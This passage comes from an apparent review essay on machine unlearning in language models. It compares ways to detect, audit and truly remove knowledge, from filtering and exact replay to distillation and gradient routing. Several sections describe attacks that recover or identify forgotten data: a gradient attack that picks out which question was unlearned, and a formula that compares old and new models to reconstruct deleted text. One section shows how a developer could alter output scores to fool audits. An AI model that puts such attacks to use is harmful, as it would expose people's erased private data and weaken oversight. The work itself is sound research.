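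Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose it flags 95% of unlearned models and 5% of all others, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 models, of which 20 have been through unlearning. It should flag 19 of those 20, along with 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of the 68 flagged models, or 28%, have been through unlearning. In general, the share is

0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)),

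where *b* is the share of unlearned models in the group. If half of the models had been through unlearning, the same detector would be right about 95% of those it flagged.

A negative result is easier to interpret, because only one of the 932 models that the detector does not flag has been through unlearning. The auditor could also run a second detector of equal accuracy on the 68 flagged models. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would flag about 18 unlearned models and two or three others. But if both detectors react to ordinary fine-tuning, they will wrongly flag the same models.

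These figures are for whole models, whereas Chen, Pal and colleagues' accuracies are for single answers. Combining many answers from one model should reduce random errors, but it won't help if the classifier has learned the wrong distinction.

### Finding out what a model forgot

In a membership attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the forget set in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They assumed that the attacker has an unlearned model and a list of questions, exactly one of which the model has unlearned. The attacker has to pick out that question without knowing its original answer.

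*FUMA*, another version of the paper, describes how Mou, Deepak and colleagues made each copy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn one question, mostly with gradient difference. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The table shows how often different attacks picked the right question out of five, across 101 models.

| What the attacker uses | Correct first choice (%) |
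|---|---|
| A random guess | 20 |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 23 |
| How improbable the model finds each question | 20 |
| How much its improbability changed after unlearning | 49 |
| Gradient size, all weights | 41 |
| Gradient size, adapter relative to other weights | 99 |

The gradient measures how much each weight would change if someone trained the model on the question. Unlearning seems to leave the model unusually sensitive around the forgotten question, mostly in the adapter, where the training took place. With 1,000 candidates, the best attack still identified the forgotten question 98% of the time. In a further test on 30 models, it first narrowed down the subject, then found the right question among 2,878 in 90% of cases.

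The 99% figure depends on access to the weights with the adapter still separate. A developer who merges the adapter into the other weights before release would remove the comparison that made the attack so accurate. Gradients in the original weights alone gave 33%, which is above chance but much less alarming. Mou and colleagues argue that the attack should extend to unlearning that changes all the weights, because the size of the adapter made little difference, but this is weak support because every model they tested had an adapter.

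The attacker also knows that one of the questions must be right. Without that knowledge, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 144 of 2,878 questions by mistake. Munis, Sabato and colleagues attempt a more realistic task, using internal features to sort data into retained, forgotten and never seen. An investigator needs the third category because a model that answers a question badly may never have learned the answer.

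The attack traced unlearning with greater confidence when Mou and colleagues trained for longer or unlearned more questions on the same subject. A developer who keeps training to make sure a fact is gone may therefore make it easier to find out which fact was removed.

#### Forgetting as a signature

Developers can also use this kind of mark to prove that a model is theirs. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose 100 harmless questions that a model answers confidently and train it to make those answers very unlikely. A developer who suspects that another model is a copy can then ask it the same questions. A copy should give the suppressed answers a probability below one in a thousand, whereas other models usually give at least some of them a higher probability.

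All 100 questions revealed the mark in a marked model, and the model's average score on 18 ordinary tasks fell only from 0.640 to 0.631. The mark often survived when the researchers blended the model's weights with those of another model, but it faded with further training on ordinary conversations. After 1,000 steps, 87% of the questions still revealed it, and after 20,000 only 23% did. This is more evidence that suppressed answers can return without retraining on the answers themselves. It also means that failing to find the mark does not show that a model was never marked.

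### Looking for the fact itself

Finding a general trace of unlearning, or even correctly guessing which question was forgotten, doesn't show that the answer is still in the model. Researchers often look for the answer by training a probe on the model's internal activity, but the probe may learn the fact during training rather than detect it in the model.

Suppose we train a probe on five questions about our minor novelist's birthplace, each labelled with the answer "Trieste", and it then answers a sixth correctly. The probe may have learned to recognise the novelist and output "Trieste", which it could also do with a model that had never learned where she was born. A better design trains the probe on other people, including some born in Trieste, and tests it on the novelist. The probe can then succeed only if the model's activity for her resembles its activity for the others born there.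 The experimenter should also run the test on a model that was never taught her birthplace, since an Italian surname might be enough of a clue.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used both precautions to find out which tests for hidden knowledge can be trusted. Kaleem taught GPT-2 and a small Qwen model the birth cities of invented people, then, in some models, froze the lower layers and unlearned the facts only in the layers above. These models stopped giving the cities but must still have stored them. Kaleem compared them with a model that had never been taught the cities.

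The score is the chance that a randomly chosen fact rates higher in the unlearned model than in the never-taught one, so 0.5 means no difference. The models' answers gave scores of 0.51 to 0.58, although the facts were certainly present. Probes scored much higher, as did a relearning test, which retrained the models on half of the facts and tested them on the other half. The table shows scores for Qwen, except that the relearning range in the top row and the whole last column also cover GPT-2.

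| Unlearned model | Probe, last layer | Relearning | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known to be present | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| NPO | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

The probe found nothing in the RMU model, yet that model relearned much better than a never-taught one. Something that helped it relearn had survived in a form this probe could not detect. The evidence is weaker for the NPO model, because Kaleem had only one never-taught model for the relearning test and so could not tell how much scores vary by chance. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

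A successful probe can also mislead, because it may show only that a prompt is familiar, as could have happened in Rupa and Andy's experiment. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that simple probes could still read forgotten data after apparently successful unlearning. They treat information shared by the model before and after unlearning as residual knowledge, and found that it was associated with vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the data. That association makes their measure useful, but the shared information could also include what an Italian surname suggests about a person, which a model never taught the data could infer too.

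#### Scores that are too low

A score far below chance is evidence too. Someone who guesses on a hundred questions with four options each should get about 25 right. If she gets only five, she probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

The last column of the table shows the same pattern. A score of 0.10 is as far from chance as 0.90, and means that unlearning made the right city much less likely than in a model that never learned it. Even RMU, which had the mildest effect, lowered the average log-probability by 7.8, which corresponds to a probability about 2,400 times smaller. To avoid one particular city, a model needs some information about which city to avoid, so an attacker might look for the answer that is suspiciously unlikely.

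Part of the drop came from general damage. NPO also lowered the probability of correct answers about people no model had learned about, though by less. An auditor therefore needs two comparisons: facts that no model was taught, and a model that was never taught the facts being unlearned.

Unlearning can also leave the right answers too likely. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) looked at models that matched a retrained one on the wordings used in unlearning. On new wordings, these models had a loss 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts, which made the right answers about 17 times more likely. This is the opposite of the suspiciously low probabilities, though Kaleem cites it as the same phenomenon. A model could have both faults, suppressing the answer too much on one wording and hardly at all on another, and an average over all wordings might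 then look normal.

Small score differences in either direction mean little, because scores also changed when Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining. The scores for most individual facts changed by less than 0.93, but some changed by more.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Exact unlearning by retraining should leave no knowledge of the forget set in the new model. Yet *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that exact unlearning can still help an attacker who also has the old model, because the difference between the two models indicates what the developer removed.

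Their attack scores each possible next token by

*p*_new × (*p*_old / *p*_new)^*w*,

where *p*_old and *p*_new are the token's probabilities in the two models and *w* sets how much weight the change gets. Suppose the old model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.40 and "Trieste" 0.30 as the novelist's birthplace, so that it would normally answer "Vienna". After retraining, "Vienna" rises to 0.50 and "Trieste" falls to 0.10. With *w* set to 2, "Vienna" scores 0.32 and "Trieste" 0.90. The attacker now has the right answer, which neither model would have given as its first choice. The attack also ignores tokens that the old model found extremely unlikely, because small changes in these can produce nonsense.

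Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on several collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the text left out. The attacker knew the beginning of each omitted text, or details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The table shows the percentage of texts for which the attack recovered every missing word.

| Missing text | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
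|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News, Llama 2 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Fictitious authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Simulated medical records | 0.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Retraining worked well against anyone who had only the new model. The old model leaked a lot by itself, and comparing it with the new model revealed more. The paper's later version, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, therefore limits its claim to cases where both models' token scores are exposed. This happens whenever a developer releases weights and later replaces them, since people keep copies. An attacker could also have saved the scores from an online service before the update.

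The defences did not work well. Retraining with extra, unrelated text made comparing the old and new models only slightly less useful, even with ten times as much unrelated text as forgotten text. Adding enough random noise to the training removed most of the advantage of having both models, but ruined much of what the new model was supposed to keep.

### Auditors and attackers

Unlearning traces would give a regulator poor proof that a company has acted on a deletion request. A trace shows at most that the developer did something to the model, and one of the clearest traces appeared in models in which Kaleem had deliberately left the facts. The absence of a trace doesn't prove that a company did nothing either, since a retrained model need not show one.

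Auditors can do better if the developer gives them the forget set, the model's weights and, for comparison, a model that was never trained on that set. Yang and Yeung tested whether a model still favours the forgotten facts. In all 45 trials, their test rejected a model that had learned the facts, and in 44 it accepted one retrained without them. But a dishonest developer can alter a model to pass. When Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the output scores of the forgotten answers, the altered models passed every output test in 12 of the 45 trials, so an audit needs to examine more than a model's outputs.

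The risk to privacy depends on what an attacker has access to. A model's ordinary answers may reveal that it has undergone unlearning, which usually harms nobody. Its weights may reveal which person or question the developer wanted it to forget, and that could harm someone who asked a company to erase her medical history. A copy of the model from before unlearning can expose the forgotten text itself. Secrecy about what was removed matters less for dangerous knowledge, because developers often say openly that they have tried to remove material on biological weapons.

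Detection is therefore useful in an audit with controlled access, where the results stay private. It is a poor reason to publish models from before and after a deletion request, or to leave a separate adapter in a public release. In privacy cases, the harm from either practice probably outweighs the benefit of letting outsiders check whether the deletion worked.

### Inhibition or any targeted change

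Inhibition would give an answer an abnormally low probability, but so would interference from a strong rival answer. NPO and RMU both had this effect, even though they change models in quite different ways. The gradient attack finds where recent training concentrated, regardless of what that training did to the memory. Exact retraining involves no inhibition, yet attackers can still exploit differences between the retrained model and the old one.

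The marks therefore seem to come from making a targeted change, not from inhibition in particular. A direct test would apply the same unlearning procedure to facts that a model had never learned. If the right answers became just as improbable and the gradients just as large, the marks could not be signs of a suppressed memory. Psychologists could run the equivalent test by asking innocent people to avoid thinking about a ring they had never stolen, and checking whether the later brain wave still grew.

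## What it would take to remove knowledge

A model has lost a fact from storage if it performs the same on every measure, including relearning speed, as models that were never trained on the fact. Training involves chance, so the comparison needs several of these models. If ten of them take between 45 and 55 steps to learn our novelist's birthplace and the unlearned model takes 20, the unlearned model has kept some information about it. If it takes 50, it matches them on relearning speed, but it still has to match them on the other measures.

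One test can refute a claim of storage loss if it finds a difference between the unlearned model and never-taught models given the same treatment. Passing any number of tests can't prove the claim, because the next one might find a difference. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a pass can mislead. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the other's output probabilities in both languages until the two hardly differed. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one still learned it much faster.

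Inspecting the weights doesn't prove that knowledge was removed either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that two datasets with nothing in common can produce the same weights, so the weights can't prove which data the developer used. But two models with identical weights hold the same information and do equally well on every test. The strongest evidence of removal therefore comes from how the developer made the model.

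### Never learning the material

A developer can filter out the unwanted material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

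The filtered models resisted learning the forbidden subject even after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid the effects of a method that scrambles internal activity.

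Filtering keeps a model from learning the material in the first place, so it isn't a form of forgetting. The nearest human parallel is the item method, in which people probably never properly learn the words they are told to forget. They still read each word once, just as a model still sees some of the material when the filter misses a few documents. The students in Geiselman and Bagheri's experiment seemed to gain little from that first reading when they studied the words again. A model that has seen only a few missed documents may likewise learn the material only slightly faster if it is later trained on it, but larger models might learn more from those documents.

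O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the right ones harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions, where picking the longest answer was enough to score 46% on the original test.

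A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer along with each question, the models did well. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined such passages with further training. This limits what removal can achieve, but it isn't evidence against storage loss, because any model that reads well could use such a passage without having been taught the subject.

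### Training again without the data

A deletion request that arrives after training comes too late for filtering, but a developer who has kept good records can retrain from partway through. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves copies of the model during training. To delete an example, the system returns to the last copy saved before the model trained on it, then repeats the rest of the training with a blank in the example's place.

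In one experiment, X deleted a random 5% of the examples from a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. All 2,775,208,960 parameters of the resulting model matched those from a separate run without those examples, so no relearning test could distinguish the two models.

The method saves little time when the deleted examples are scattered. If *m* examples appear at random points in a long run, the system has to repeat on average about

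*m* / (*m* + 1)

of the training. That is half of it for one example and 95% for twenty. In the 2.8-billion-parameter experiment, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183.

The guarantee also covers only the training that the developer logged. X started from models that had already finished pre-training, so anything they had learned then about the deleted text would remain. The match is also to one particular rerun, which leaves gaps where the deleted examples were. Closing those gaps is an equally reasonable way to retrain, but it produced different weights.

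Outsiders still have to trust that the developer did what it says. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes that the developer supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the new training set excludes the deleted record. The paper demonstrates this for regression and neural networks, but not for anything like a modern language model.

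### Copying behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues found a method that takes less compute by changing one part of their Korean experiment. They trained a network with random weights to copy the English-only model, and it later learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. A new network has no old weights in which Korean could survive, so it can pick up Korean only if the outputs it copies contain some.

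Developers who want a model to unlearn something don't usually have a model that was never taught it to copy. So Lee and colleagues used ordinary methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a new network to copy the suppressed model. The copies resisted relearning far better than the suppressed models did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on English.

The copy can learn any knowledge that remains in its teacher's outputs. A parallel experiment on arithmetic aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One suppressed model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, while another solved only 1.3%. The copy of the first model was less resistant to relearning than the copy of the second. A model that no longer gives one wording of a fact but still gives a paraphrase would probably pass the fact on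 too.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They set

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights,

then trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the network starts afresh. More damage made the forgetting harder to reverse but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the models were as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing. The developers of such a model would need to label only 0.01% of its training data.

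Those results come from small models built for the purpose. On Gemma 2, a released model with two billion parameters, the researchers used mild damage and little repair. Hazardous knowledge became harder to restore, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used far less text than the original training. That is plausible, but it still needs to be tested with a longer repair on a large model.

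### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

If a model stored all its knowledge of biology in one part of its network, a developer could delete that part. Gradient routing is a training method meant to make this possible. Training on text about the unwanted subject updates only a reserved part of the network, which the developer later sets to zero.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia this way, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. They also trained models on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. The last column gives Ebbinghaus's savings,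 using the strictly filtered model as a proxy for one that was never taught biology.

| Model | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens (millions) | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 | 0.07 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 | 0 |
| Reserved part deleted | 350 | 92 | 0 |

After RMU, most of the biology was still easy to recover, whereas deleting the part of the model reserved for biology left no measurable savings when the model relearned it. The strictly filtered model is an imperfect stand-in for one that never saw biology, because other articles mention biology in passing. Gradient routing also made the model slightly worse in general, by about as much as cutting its training compute by 5 or 6% would have. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the later part of its relearning looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

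Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are unreliable. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on just under one million tokens of it.

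Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module, in models of up to five billion parameters. They measured what remained after deletion by finding how much of an ordinary model's training would give equally good predictions. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training. For a model with the relevant module deleted, the figure was 61%. Much of what looks like leftover knowledge is therefore general knowledge about stories.

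When the subjects were realistic ones such as virology and half the labels were missing, the figures were 60% for modules and 85% for filtering. Deleted subjects were also about as hard to relearn as filtered ones, though the researchers retrained with only about half a million tokens. One training run replaced five filtered ones. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

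#### Moving knowledge that is already there

Those methods require a new training run, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They add new experts, train the router to send hazardous text to them, and continue training the old experts on general text without the new ones. They then delete the new experts and use a light round of RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

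The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life science. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Experts deleted: before | Experts deleted: after | RMU alone: before | RMU alone: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

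Putting the new experts back into the Qwen model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they held much of what it needed to answer. But these results are weaker evidence of removal than they look, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models with the new experts attached and deleted the experts afterwards. The experts could therefore absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. An attacker would have only the released model, so anything it relearned would go into the remaining weights.

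In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts reduced accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up then reduced it to 29.6%. This model may have recovered the most because most of its drop came from the clean-up rather than from deletion. A version of each model that was never taught the knowledge would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing, but models of this size are very expensive to train.

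Researchers have begun to use gradient routing on behaviour as well as knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to models with eight billion parameters in reinforcement learning and models with 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

### Facts a model can work out

Suppose a developer removes every statement of our novelist's birthplace from the training data, but leaves in the facts that she has a twin brother, Carlo, and that he was born in Trieste. A model trained on the remaining data can still infer that she was born there too. By the never-taught standard, an unlearned model that can make the same inference has completely forgotten her birthplace, though she would probably disagree if she had requested the deletion.

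The model has no stored record of her birthplace, but anyone can still get the model to infer it. Whether removing the record is enough depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability also has to stop the model from inferring what was removed.

*Deep unlearning* tries to do this by also removing facts from which the target follows. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target. Of the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, they choose the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence. If the model is 90% sure that the novelist is Carlo's twin and 60% sure that Carlo was born in Trieste, the method removes Carlo's birthplace. Removing a fact that several chains share may break them all.

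The test used 100 facts about Harry Potter characters in each of two models with around 30 billion parameters. A forgetting score of 0 means the chains are as strong as before, and 1 means they are all broken. The other score is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same. These figures are for NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Facts removed | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby facts |
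|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and every supporting fact found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut is a good compromise for Qwen, but for Gemma it leaves many chains usable. It also works less well as the number of targets grows. Averaged over five unlearning methods, Qwen's forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. One likely reason is that the search misses some chains, so the method can't cut them.

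Even a perfect score would not show that the model had lost the stored facts. Wang and colleagues measure forgetting by the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and they remove the supporting facts with ordinary unlearning methods. Further training often reverses the effects of those methods, but the main experiments don't test relearning. Deep unlearning adds to the list of facts to remove, and a developer still needs one of the other routes to remove them.

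Removing supporting facts also changes the standard for comparison. If a model loses Carlo's birthplace as well as his sister's, it should be compared with a model retrained without both facts, because one retrained without only hers would still have his. Users also lose a true and harmless answer, which Carlo may be happy for people to know. That seems too much to lose to remove one person's birthplace. A similar loss may be justified when the target is a step in making a weapon, although the supporting facts there could include much of ordinary biology.

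### When blocked retrieval is enough

If a company keeps a model's weights private, users can't compress the model or transplant its internal activity. They can't retrain it either, unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Blocked retrieval may then be an adequate defence against misuse, provided the block holds when people reword a question or ask it a hundred times. The company can also screen questions and answers, and repair the block when somebody gets past it.

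Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack by Łucki and colleagues that, without changing any weights, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Blocking dangerous knowledge is therefore not enough for public models.

Real removal makes misuse of a public model harder, though still possible. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make. A reasonable goal for a developer is to release a model that gives an attacker no head start over a model that never learned the subject.

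Privacy is different, because a person who asks a company to erase her medical history may object to the company keeping it at all, even if no user can extract it. Blocking access through the interface protects her only while the block holds and the weights stay private. Shankar and colleagues set a lower standard for privacy than for dangerous knowledge, accepting a weakened internal trace on the assumption that the attacker lacks full access to the model. That may be a sensible security target, but it is a poor answer to a request for erasure. The legal requirements are less clear, and X deliberately leaves open whether even exact replay would satisfy the GDPR.

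The two aims also differ in what a developer may keep. Roland and colleagues want to save the removable modules so that approved users, such as vaccine researchers, can switch them on. For dangerous knowledge, this is an advantage over destroying it. But a company that moved someone's medical history from its public model into a saved module would still have that information.
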